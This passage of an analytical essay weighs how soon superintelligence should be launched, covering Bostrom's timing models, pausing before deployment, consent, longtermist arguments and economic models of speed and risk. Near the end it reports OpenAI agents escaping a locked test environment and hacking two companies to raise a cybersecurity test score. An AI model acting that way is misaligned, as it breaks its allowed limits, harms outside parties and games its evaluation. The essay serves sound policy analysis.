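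t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

- t* is the best number of years to wait.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence. A life expectancy of 40 years gives 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- r is the rate of safety progress. If safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a 10% yearly cut gives an r of about 0.105.

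If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. Otherwise, the best time to launch under this formula is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk at which to launch | Best wait if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0 |
| 1% | 69% | 0 |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

If the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by 1% a year, waiting a year lowers it to 49.5%, a gain of half a percentage point. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived a launch, a loss of about 1.25 points. If safety work instead cuts the risk by 10% a year, the first year of waiting gains five points for the same loss. Later years gain less because less risk is left to remove, and after 9.4 years the gains no longer make up for the deaths.

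As safety progress gets faster, the best wait first gets longer, because each year of waiting is more valuable, and then gets shorter, because the work is done sooner. With a starting risk of 50%, the wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when safety work cuts the risk by 7% or 8% a year.

In the model, about a fifth of the people alive today die during a wait of 9.4 years, even when that wait is the best choice. The rest still face a 19% chance of extinction. But with the wait, a person alive today has a 64% chance of reaching the longer life, compared with 50% if the launch happens now.

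The 1,400-year figure looks like the most doubtful number in the model, but it has little effect on the timing. If success let people live forever, the best wait in the 10% case would fall only from 9.4 to 9.1 years. A ten-year lag before the cures reached patients would also barely change the best wait, because the lag would follow the launch whenever it came. The best wait changes a great deal only if success brings little extra life. If it added just 20 years, the best wait in the 10% case would be about 19 years.

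The assumed death rate matters more, and Bostrom's figure overstates the harm of short delays. In a world of eight billion people, a yearly death rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. The model spreads deaths evenly over the years ahead, but most people alive today are unlikely to die in the next decade. At the actual rate of about 0.8%, someone who starts with a 50% risk and expects safety work to cut it by 10% a year should wait nearly 20 years, until the risk falls to about 6%. Even progress of 1% a year would justify some delay. Death rates among people alive now will rise as they age, so the best wait in the 10% case is probably between 9 and 20 years.

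### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications, one at a time. The table shows how each changes the best wait when the starting risk is 50%.

| Yearly cut in risk | Life-years only | With 3% discounting | And life after AGI twice as good | And risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 29.1 years | 0 | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
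| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting favours a longer wait here because most of the extra years are far away. At a 3% rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of about 33 years, while one of 40 years has a present value of about 18. Success then nearly doubles the value of a person's future instead of multiplying it by 35. In the now-or-never model, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%.

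Better quality of life after AGI favours an earlier launch, because delay postpones the improvement. If the improvement is large enough, discounting also starts to favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life soon. But even an infinitely good life would not justify launching regardless of the risk. With 3% discounting and a 10% yearly cut in risk, the best wait would still be about 3.6 years, because waiting would improve people's chances of living to enjoy it.

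In this model, risk aversion means that extra years count for less the more years a person already expects. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. His central setting, taken from health economics studies, fits that observation but still implies quite a high tolerance for risk, since people would accept the flip if heads gave them about 2.6 times as much life. His most cautious setting lengthens the wait in the 1% case from 4.4 to 7.1 years.

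Bostrom's broad conclusion, that it is best to wait some years but not decades, holds under all these changes if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year or more. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the best wait ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on how people value the future.

The model's best launch date can also come while the risk is still very high. With all three complications and a 10% yearly cut, the chance that everyone will die is still 21% on that date.

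### Reaching AGI quickly and pausing before deployment

The models so far treat superintelligence as something people could launch today. In a more realistic version, Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety work to advance fastest at the start of that pause. Researchers could then study the actual system, test it under tight controls and use it to help with the research. He calls this a "safety windfall". One of his eight scenarios has these stages:

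| Stage | Length | Yearly cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 5 years | 5% |
| Start of the pause | 3.6 months | 70% |
| Next part of the pause | 1 year | 25% |
| Next part of the pause | 5 years | 5% |
| Any longer pause | No limit | 2% |

If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years. It covers the two periods of fast progress and ends when progress slows. Across the eight scenarios, the best pause at that starting risk ranges from 3.6 months to 4.1 years.

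Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten the time before AGI. At a starting risk of 50%, the best plan in his model is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, because a year spent studying the finished system removes more risk than a year spent preparing for it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 80%, however, the best plan is to take the full five years to build AGI and then pause for 2.2 more.

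A comparison of four plans in this scenario, with a starting risk of 50%, shows how much the advice depends on the pause.

| Plan | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today reaches the longer life |
|---|---|---|
| AGI now, then a 1.3-year pause | 26% | 72% |
| AGI in five years, then a 1.3-year pause | 20% | 68% |
| AGI in five years, no pause | 39% | 54% |
| AGI now, no pause | 50% | 50% |

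Pausing improves people's chances far more than hurrying does, and hurrying without a pause gives the worst odds of the four. Someone who cites Bostrom in favour of speed therefore needs a reason to think the pause will happen. Bostrom acknowledges that a pause can fail in many ways, and that a leading developer can pause alone only until its competitors catch up, which he thought would take a few months.

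The advantage of hurrying also depends on the model's high death rate. At the actual rate of about 0.8%, AGI now followed by a pause gives a person alive today a 73% chance, while AGI in five years followed by a pause gives 76%. Discounting and better quality of life would strengthen the case for speed, and risk aversion would weaken it.

Another assumption behind the slogan is that all the danger from AI comes at the launch. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a model in which development is also dangerous before then. Safety research may be more productive when researchers have stronger models to study, and what they learn late has less time to go out of date. In one version of the model, half of what they know stops being useful each time capability rises by one unit. These are reasons to pause late, as Bostrom advises. But a late pause doesn't reduce the dangers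 of earlier stages, so an early pause can be better if those dangers are large.

Bostrom's last model adds safety tests, which let developers adjust the length of the pause based on the results. The tests help only if developers are willing to delay when a system fails. They are also weak, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone fails a given test only 20% of the time. Even so, in the scenario above they lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, good results allow a launch two years sooner on average, at slightly higher risk.

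### Other ways to live longer

Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long debated AI risk, and many readers disagreed with it. One complaint was that the paper's main models include only two options, superintelligence or death on the usual schedule, even though ordinary medicine might also extend life, perhaps with help from less dangerous kinds of AI.

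The best time to launch AGI depends heavily on whether ordinary medicine extends lives. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 100 years, the best wait in the 10% case would rise from 9.4 to about 17 years. In a similar example, Bostrom says that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, they might do best to wait 50 years to launch AGI. Most of them would still be alive, and the wait would add no more risk of dying than a ten-year wait does now.

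He also calculates the best pause if death rates fell to the post-AGI level as soon as AGI existed, even before anyone deployed it. In the five-year scenario with a 50% starting risk, it rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a starting risk of 80% and a lower discount rate of 1.5%, it reaches 22 years.

A reader on the forum objected that Bostrom treats such medical progress as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. The objection is fair, because Bostrom models the pace of safety research in detail and medical progress could change the results about as much. A 30% chance of major life extension without superintelligence would be a reason to wait longer than his main tables suggest.

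Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would justify a slower pace, but says that progress has been slow so far and that expensive treatments might not reach most of the world. He adds that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this work, which he sees as another reason to pause late. But if less capable AI can provide much of the medicine, people have less reason to rush the final step to superintelligence.

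Other readers proposed cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Someone confident that it works loses much less by waiting. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but he notes that hardly anyone signs up. A policy that relied on cryonics would do little for the millions who die each year without it.

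### Outcomes worse than death

In Bostrom's models, launching advanced AI either gives people long, healthy lives or kills everyone. One forum critic pointed out a third possibility, that people survive in conditions worse than death. The critic's main fear was that a few powerful people would get AI that obeyed them and use it to dominate everyone else forever.

Another reader replied that masters would have no economic use for servants once machines did every job better. The critic answered that powerful people also enjoy dominance for its own sake, and that there are many examples in history. Neither argument shows how likely such an outcome is, but even a small chance of it could matter a lot.

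Suppose there is a chance *y* that people live for 1,400 years in misery, and that each of those years is as bad as a year of good life is good. The condition for launching then becomes *x* + 2*y* < 97%, so each percentage point of *y* counts as much as two points of extinction risk. If the misery were ten times as intense, each point of *y* would count as much as eleven, and a 9% chance of misery alone would cancel the expected gain.

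The possibility that people would survive a failed launch can also favour launching. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of building one could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction. That is true only if the survivors have lives worth living. Someone who expects them to live under a permanent tyranny should tolerate a lower chance of failure than of extinction.

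### What people want besides more years

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, also writing on the forum, argued that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out much of what ordinary people care about, such as their children having happy lives, the world not ending, and living in a world they understand. People alive today have these wishes, so even a person-affecting view can count them.

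Bostrom largely accepts this. He says that concern for children favours a longer wait, but many people have ageing parents they want to save, which favours a shorter one. He thinks the two may roughly cancel out. He responds to the wish for an understandable world by saying that most people already can't explain the devices they use, and that AI could be a good teacher. He concedes that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he has not done.

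Another forum reader re-ran the basic model to measure how much such a wish could matter. The reader reproduced Bostrom's table of best waits, apart from one incorrect entry, then supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, purely self-interested people would do best to wait eight months, and their life expectancy would be 1,120 years. People willing to give up the 10% would wait 11 years and still have a life expectancy of 1,008 years. The extra decade would lower the risk of extinction from 19% to about 6%.

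In this case, present people therefore lose relatively little on average if the wait is longer than the model's optimum. The loss is very uneven, because those who die during the extra decade lose everything that a successful launch would have given them. Still, a modest concern for anything beyond one's own lifespan can lengthen the recommended wait from months to years.

### Consent and the meaning of 97%

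The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that most people would make anything like the trade-offs in these models. He suspects they would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and would reject even 1%. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people would accept more risk if they thought the matter through, and he does not want a kind of paternalism that offers people longer lives in exchange for a large risk of killing them all.

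His other main criticism is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban on superintelligence, but that developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In medical ethics, a surgeon needs the patient's permission to operate but not to refrain from operating. By analogy, developers would need consent to build superintelligence but not to delay it, even though the people who die during a delay have not consented to it.

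Consent is also the weakest point in the surgery comparison. A heart patient chooses to risk his own life, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be risking everyone's, including the lives of people who had refused. Bostrom replies that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, just as a doctor can describe the odds and leave the decision to the patient. That defends his calculations, but people still need a legitimate way to decide before anyone acts on them.

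Häggström and Kulveit suspect the paper will influence policy in a way its author can disown. They call this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that the world should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that hurrying would maximise life-years under certain assumptions. Bostrom admitted on the forum that people might well quote the paper that way. He also said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct on its own, and that he sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics.

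The 97% figure is the easiest part of the paper to misuse. One reader pointed out that the simple model would equally justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom answered that he meant the figure only to mark the point at which launching stops raising average life expectancy, not to show that such a risk is acceptable. The simple model leaves out how the gains are shared and how much people value extra years when they already have many. He added that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not.

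That reply addresses the 97% figure but not the paper's broader message. Bostrom writes in the abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", and in the conclusion he offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as practical advice, although he also writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

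## Whether present people or future generations should decide the pace

Bostrom's 2026 timing models count only people alive now. In a preface to the forum version, he says he had planned to analyse the timing for future generations too, but set that work aside and may never finish it. He made the central argument about future generations more than twenty years earlier, and it favours caution far more strongly than his new models do.

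The difference comes from whose interests count. On an impersonal view, the wellbeing of everyone who might ever live matters, including people not yet conceived, so extinction would mean the loss of every later generation as well as the death of eight billion people. On a person-affecting view, extinction does not harm those later generations, because they would never exist.

### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

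*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an argument for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about ten trillion stars. If a future civilisation could support ten billion people around each one, it would have 10^23 people at a time, and more than ten trillion new lives would begin every second. Each second of delay in settling those stars therefore loses that many possible lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

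Utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, seem to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology. Bostrom concludes that they should put safety first instead, because a delay removes a small part of a very long future and extinction removes all of it. If the future lasts *T* years and each year is equally valuable, a delay of *D* years is worthwhile when:

*D* < cut in extinction risk × *T*

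If the future lasts one billion years, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to ten million years (0.01 × 1,000,000,000). A one-year delay is justified if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. The result depends on the length of the future but not on the number of people around each star, because the same kind of lives are lost to both delay and extinction.

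Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay, which he compared with the loss from extinction. Many later writers use the phrase for the loss from extinction instead, according to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good.

The result is very sensitive to discounting. If each year counts for 0.1% less than the one before, a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth only about ten years of delay, and at 1% it is worth about one year. Bostrom says his conclusion holds under some discounting, but the ten-million-year figure doesn't hold under even a tiny constant rate. Most utilitarians reject such discounting.

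Without discounting, the risks of faster science could outweigh its benefits even if the future is far shorter than a billion years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of faster science in general against the dangers of new technology. On its figures, someone who expected people ten times as rich as today's to survive for more than 10,000 years might think faster science not worth the risk, even if superforecasters are right about the danger.

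Philosophers call the broader outlook longtermism. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) traces it to the possibility that our descendants will survive for a very long time and settle much of the universe. Some people who want to slow AI down don't rely on it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calls longtermism an impractical detour, because the possibility that AI will kill everyone by 2030 is reason enough to act. He is also wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers of future people, since the results could make it seem wrong to cross a street.

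### Barnett's case for people alive today

Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, gives the fullest reply from a supporter of acceleration. His argument has five main premises:

1. Nobody can predict what a policy will do over millions of years. Experts still disagree about the effects of housing policy over 20 or 30 years, despite having plenty of data.
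2. The benefits of AI to people alive today, such as faster medical progress and higher incomes, are much easier to predict.
3. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that killed everyone would probably survive, build a civilisation and perhaps settle space themselves.
4. A utilitarian who calls that outcome an astronomical loss has to show that the AI civilisation would be worth less than a human one.
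5. Delay has to change the long run permanently. It achieves little on that scale if AI takes control anyway a century later.

Barnett agrees that human extinction would be a disaster for the people it killed, but he argues that this makes it one very large harm among others, to be weighed against the lives AI could save. He would accept a one-year delay in AI that cut the extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one percentage point.

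Those two judgements fit the arithmetic for people alive today. In a population of eight billion, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. About 62 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay has to cut the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. For an impersonal utilitarian who assumes a billion-year future, the required cut is almost eight million times smaller. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is and how much a pause would help could therefore still disagree about almost any proposed delay.

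### Whether extinction is a predictable long-run effect

Barnett's first premise is true of most policies, because their effects fade or get mixed up with later events. Extinction is an exception. If everyone dies in 2035 and nothing replaces them, we can know without a detailed forecast that there will still be nobody in the year one million.

Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, similarly argues that people can make broad predictions without knowing the details. Someone shown a rainforest for the first time couldn't list its animals but could guess that they eat and drink. Someone told five million years ago that humans were coming couldn't have predicted much about chimpanzees, but might have guessed that humans would dominate them and that their numbers would fall. Guthmann adds that Barnett can't treat the harms of AI as unknowable and its benefits as guaranteed. Drugs based on the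 hormone GLP-1 took about half a century to develop, and Guthmann expects that even AGI in 2030 would have little effect on the drugs people take until the early 2040s.

The third premise is Barnett's strongest answer, because if AI systems replace humanity, the future isn't empty. Another reader, Toby Tremlett, points out that this depends on how humanity dies out. Someone might use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AI systems could run power stations without people. The computers would soon stop, and Bostrom's original argument would apply in full. Tremlett thinks this kind of extinction is unlikely, but on the impersonal view even a small chance of it would matter a great deal.

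If AI systems do survive, the argument depends on the fourth and fifth premises. A reader, Denkenberger, replied that human and AI civilisations are very unlikely to be equally valuable, and that over an astronomical future even a tiny difference adds up to an enormous amount. Barnett answered that this assumes people who avoid an AI takeover now will stay in control for billions of years, and that if they would lose control later anyway, avoiding a takeover now gains only the time in between. Denkenberger also thought eventual loss of control was likely, but said the stakes would still be astronomical even if it were 99.9999999% certain.

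That last claim is right when the comparison is with the lives of people today, but it can fail for a comparison with delay, because delay also loses an astronomical number of lives. The table extends the billion-year example to a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of a takeover.

| Chance that avoiding a takeover now keeps humans in control for good | Delay worth accepting if an AI civilisation is worth 10% less than a human one | Delay worth accepting if it is worth nothing |
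|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 million years | 10 million years |
| 1% | 11,000 years | 10 million years |
| One in a million | 13 months | 10 million years |
| One in a billion | 10 hours | 10 million years |

The right-hand column never changes because, if an AI civilisation is worthless, delay loses value only in the cases where humans stay in control. The value of AI successors therefore matters even more than how long human control would last. The full argument for caution still applies for a utilitarian who thinks AI systems can't be conscious. Barnett considers that view confused, since he sees no reason why only biological brains could produce something of moral value.

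Dylan Richardson, another reader, doubts that anyone can be confident either way. AI minds might have only brief flashes of experience, or might suffer constantly. Others asked whether humans are fair judges, since dinosaurs would presumably have objected to the extinction that helped mammals flourish. If an AI civilisation is as likely to be better than a human one as worse, the long-run differences cancel out and the interests of living people decide the matter, as Barnett wants. But uncertainty alone doesn't make the differences cancel. Someone who thinks an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worthless or as good as a human one should expect it to be worth half as much on average.

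Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, has the impression that longtermists now worry more about AI risks other than extinction, possibly because alignment looks more promising than it did and the US government looks less trustworthy. A permanent dictatorship would meet Barnett's fifth premise without killing anyone. It would also be harder to predict than extinction, because a regime has to keep itself in power, while extinction is permanent once it happens.

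### People who might never exist

A person-affecting view avoids these questions about the far future, but it has trouble accounting for future people. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom applies it to people who exist now and people who will come to exist, and notes in a footnote that the second group can be left out almost entirely. Any major policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so within a few generations it produces a different set of people, and no particular person born in 2200 is better or worse off because of it.

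Person-affecting views face the non-identity problem. Suppose one AI policy would leave a polluted world in 2200 and another would leave a clean one. The people in the polluted world would have lives worth living, and they wouldn't have been born under the other policy. On a strict person-affecting view, neither they nor anyone else would have a complaint. Most people would still say the first policy was worse.

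In *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the non-identity problem defeats every version of the person-affecting view. He concludes that, other things equal, people are required to create lives that would be good. Many find this hard to accept because it seems to make having happy children a duty. If he is right, the happiness of future generations is probably a reason to prevent extinction, in addition to the interests of people alive now.

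A forum reader defended Bostrom's focus on the living by saying that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. The reader cited falling birth rates as evidence that people put their family's comfort ahead of having more descendants. Falling birth rates show that people don't try to maximise the number of future lives, but not that they are indifferent to whether there are any. If everyone alive became infertile tomorrow but otherwise lived happily to old age, most people would surely call it a catastrophe.

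A moderate view needs a limit on how much the whole future can count, because giving each future person a small weight isn't enough. If each of 10^23 future people counted for a millionth as much as a living person, together they would still outweigh everyone alive by more than ten million to one. Someone who valued humanity's survival as much as the lives of all eight billion people alive would accept a year's delay only if it cut the risk by about 0.4 percentage points, instead of 0.8. This person would accept twice as much delay as Barnett's arithmetic allows, but far less than ten million years.

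### Priority to the old, the sick and the poor

The best date for launching superintelligence differs even among people alive today. Bostrom argues that those who are old, sick or poor should generally want it sooner, because they have less to lose if it goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, and many can't wait for the risk to fall. He also argues that prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, favours a faster timeline than his main models do.

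Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone and a year's work would cut that to 18%. An 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying during the year has an 80% chance of reaching the longer life if the launch happens now and a 77% chance if it happens in a year. For a 20-year-old, whose chance of dying during the year is 0.07%, waiting raises the chance from 80% to 82%. In a group with two 20-year-olds for every 80-year-old, waiting is better on average, but launching now is better if the 80-year-olds' interests count double.

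That result depends on treating the older person as worse off. Someone aged 80 has fewer years left but has already had more than most people ever get. Bostrom rejects counting those past years against the older person. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill both at 30. A single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it just for having lived less so far. He prefers to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, the people with the shortest expected total are now around 80, because younger people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress.

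The main challenge to his conclusion is what he calls the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much beyond it adds little. On this view, the 80-year-old has almost nothing to gain from a launch, and the young have a great deal to lose. A 20-year-old might expect to live 47 of the 50 years before turning 70. Perfect medicine would raise that to about 49, which would justify an extinction risk of only 4% if the choice is to launch now or never. If every year of a 1,400-year life counted equally, the same person could accept a risk of about 96%.

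Bostrom argues that the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. If people could be healthy at 90, with their friends still alive, he sees no reason why their years should stop being valuable. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life to have excellent health for the rest. These patients wanted the time even in poor condition, which is strong evidence against the idea that life after 70 is worth little to the people living it.

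The "full cup" view also does not rule out a risky launch. If life after a successful launch were twice as good, the 20-year-old could accept a risk of about 52% even if no year after 70 counted. To persuade people who hold this view, an advocate should therefore talk about quality of life rather than longevity.

Two other problems for Bostrom's argument are harder to answer. First, he ranks people by how their lives would go without AGI, but if a launch kills everyone, the worst-off people are small children, who die after only a few years of life. A prioritarian who looks at how lives actually turn out has a strong reason to avoid that outcome. Second, the poor gain from speed only if the treatments reach them, which unequal incomes could delay for years, whereas a failed launch would kill them at the same time as everyone else.

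### Consent to a shared risk

Häggström opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* with a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should try to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Sensible passengers would refuse. Häggström contrasts the driver, who at least asks, with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has asked few or none of the eight billion people his company's models might put at risk.

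The bridge is an easy case because five minutes is worth so little. The passengers might agree to cross if one of them were having a heart attack and the hospital was on the other side. Even then the driver would need to ask the others, and a gain for the average passenger wouldn't settle whether to cross. In the example of the 20-year-olds and the 80-year-old, giving the older person extra weight makes an early launch better overall while lowering both young people's chances.

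Getting everyone's consent is difficult. Giving each person a veto would amount to a ban, but the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, holds that anything less isn't informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Few elections on any subject have met those conditions.

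People could also accept the risk of each step without agreeing to the total risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases.

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their systems. Developers can answer that people choose to use them, but someone who pays for a chatbot has agreed to use a product, and can't accept an extinction risk on behalf of a neighbour who has never used one. The neighbour has few other ways to object. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found five AI risks with more than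 a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. That level of risk would be intolerable under many frameworks for governing risk, but AI lacks most of the binding standards and liability rules that protect people from other dangerous industries.

Developers may also judge the risk by values that most people don't share. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a large fraction of people who work on AI lean towards utilitarianism, and some might risk human extinction for a universe full of happy AIs. It is unclear how many would do so. But anyone who accepts Barnett's argument that AI successors could be as valuable as humans no longer has the main utilitarian reason for treating extinction as uniquely bad. The objection about consent still applies, because it doesn't depend on what the successors are worth.

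Patients who die because the law delayed a cure also have a reasonable complaint against the law. Barnett favours a presumption of liberty and points out that governments can slow AI only by stopping people from doing what they would otherwise be free to do. The patients' complaint is weaker when the cure endangers others, since a right to seek treatment doesn't normally include a right to risk strangers' lives.

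It can sometimes be fair to impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. Ambulances speed through red lights and sometimes kill pedestrians. People accept this because the danger is small, public rules limit it, and anyone might need an ambulance one day. Similarly, a low and well-tested risk from AI could be fair to impose if voters had approved the limit and everyone had access to the cures. A company that set its own limit would not meet these conditions.

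A vote could still treat dying people badly, because most voters are neither very old nor very ill. Bostrom warns that if the people who control the launch always come from a group that would do better to wait, each generation may postpone it again, and those about to die will lose out every time. Voters could reduce that danger by deciding in advance what level of safety would be enough to launch.

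## Whether a slower pace would make AI safer

Using Bostrom's timing formula to find the best length of a delay requires knowing how quickly safety work reduces the risk, and nobody knows that. People who accept that AI is dangerous but still defend premise 5 usually argue that extra time would do little to make AI safer, or that a slowdown would create dangers of its own.

### How faster growth could lower the total risk

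The best-known economic argument that speed can be safer comes from *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2020 and later extended with Phil Trammell. Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build technologies that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra consumption, as in Jones's formulas. A rich society therefore puts more of its money and scientists into safety, and the yearly risk eventually falls. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* explains, faster growth can make each year more dangerous and still lower the total risk, because there are fewer dangerous years.

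Trammell and Aschenbrenner also distinguish risk that builds up over time from risk that comes with each advance. Suppose a world with nuclear weapons has the same small chance of destroying itself every year until it invents a good defence. Inventing the defence in half the time halves the exposure, even if nobody spends more on safety. The table uses invented numbers for a dangerous period that would last 100 years at the normal rate of progress.

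| Speed of progress | Dangerous years | Risk per year | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Doubled, same yearly risk | 50 | 0.2% | 10% |
| Doubled, yearly risk doubles | 50 | 0.4% | 18% |
| Doubled, yearly risk triples | 50 | 0.6% | 26% |

Doubling the speed lowers the total risk only if the yearly risk less than doubles.

The argument for hurrying through a dangerous stage is much weaker when the danger comes from the technology that people are speeding up. If the risk arises each time a company trains a stronger model, going faster doesn't reduce it, because the company still takes the same steps and has less time between them to find out what went wrong. Hurrying also helps only if the next stage is safer, and most people who worry about AI expect it to become more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

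The benefit from wealth depends on growth across the whole economy. Suppose a policy brings AGI forward from 2032 to 2030 while incomes grow by 2% a year. People would then face AGI about 4% poorer than they would have been in 2032, and with two fewer years of safety research. Advocates can reply that AI itself will make people richer before then, but the median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected less than one percentage point of extra growth a year before 2030, even if AI progressed rapidly.

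In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) notes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result holds only if stagnation is dangerous, and that it treats technology as a single quantity that rises faster or slower. The result therefore has little bearing on a policy that speeds up only AI. Growiec and Prettner examine a case in which extinction risk rises with consumption, so growth itself adds to the danger. When gamma is above 1, their planner tolerates very little of that risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

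Delaying AI carries some risk because a well-behaved superintelligence might help prevent other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined. Suppose those other risks add up to 0.1% a year. A year's delay that cuts the risk from AI from 10% to 9.5% then removes about five times as much risk as it adds. If a year of safety work removed only 0.05 percentage points, the delay would make extinction slightly more likely.

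### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reached a more cautious conclusion in 2024. In their model, a new technology might cause irreversible harm, and society learns over time whether it will. The best plan is to adopt it gradually, expanding its use as time passes without a disaster. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, people should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly.

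Joshua Gans replied in 2025 that people often learn about a technology's harms only by using it. He argued that faster adoption is generally better because slow adoption also slows this learning.

A simple example shows why the two models lead to different recommendations. A new technology has a 90% chance of being safe and worth $10 billion a year. It has a 10% chance of being worthless and doing permanent damage of $200 billion if everyone uses it, or $20 billion if a tenth of people do.

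| Choice in the first year | Expected result that year | What people learn |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses it | −$11 billion | Whether it is safe |
| A tenth of people use it | −$1.1 billion | Whether it is safe |
| Nobody uses it | $0 | Whether it is safe, but only if time alone reveals this |

Waiting is best if a year of it would reveal the answer. If people can learn the answer only by using the technology, waiting achieves nothing, and a small trial provides the same knowledge as full use at a tenth of the cost. Even full use would then be better than waiting forever, because the technology is worth an average of $9 billion a year once people know the answer.

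Gans's argument is strong for ordinary harms. No laboratory test could fully show how chatbots affect schoolchildren's work habits. The argument fails for the largest harms, because a disaster that kills everyone leaves no one to learn from it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training. OpenAI was able to learn from this failure only because the damage was small.

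*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can't scale back down. The company knows at least as much about the dangers as the regulator, but it may ignore harm to other people or gain more than society does from success. The regulator has to write rules without knowing what the company knows or how much it cares about the harm.

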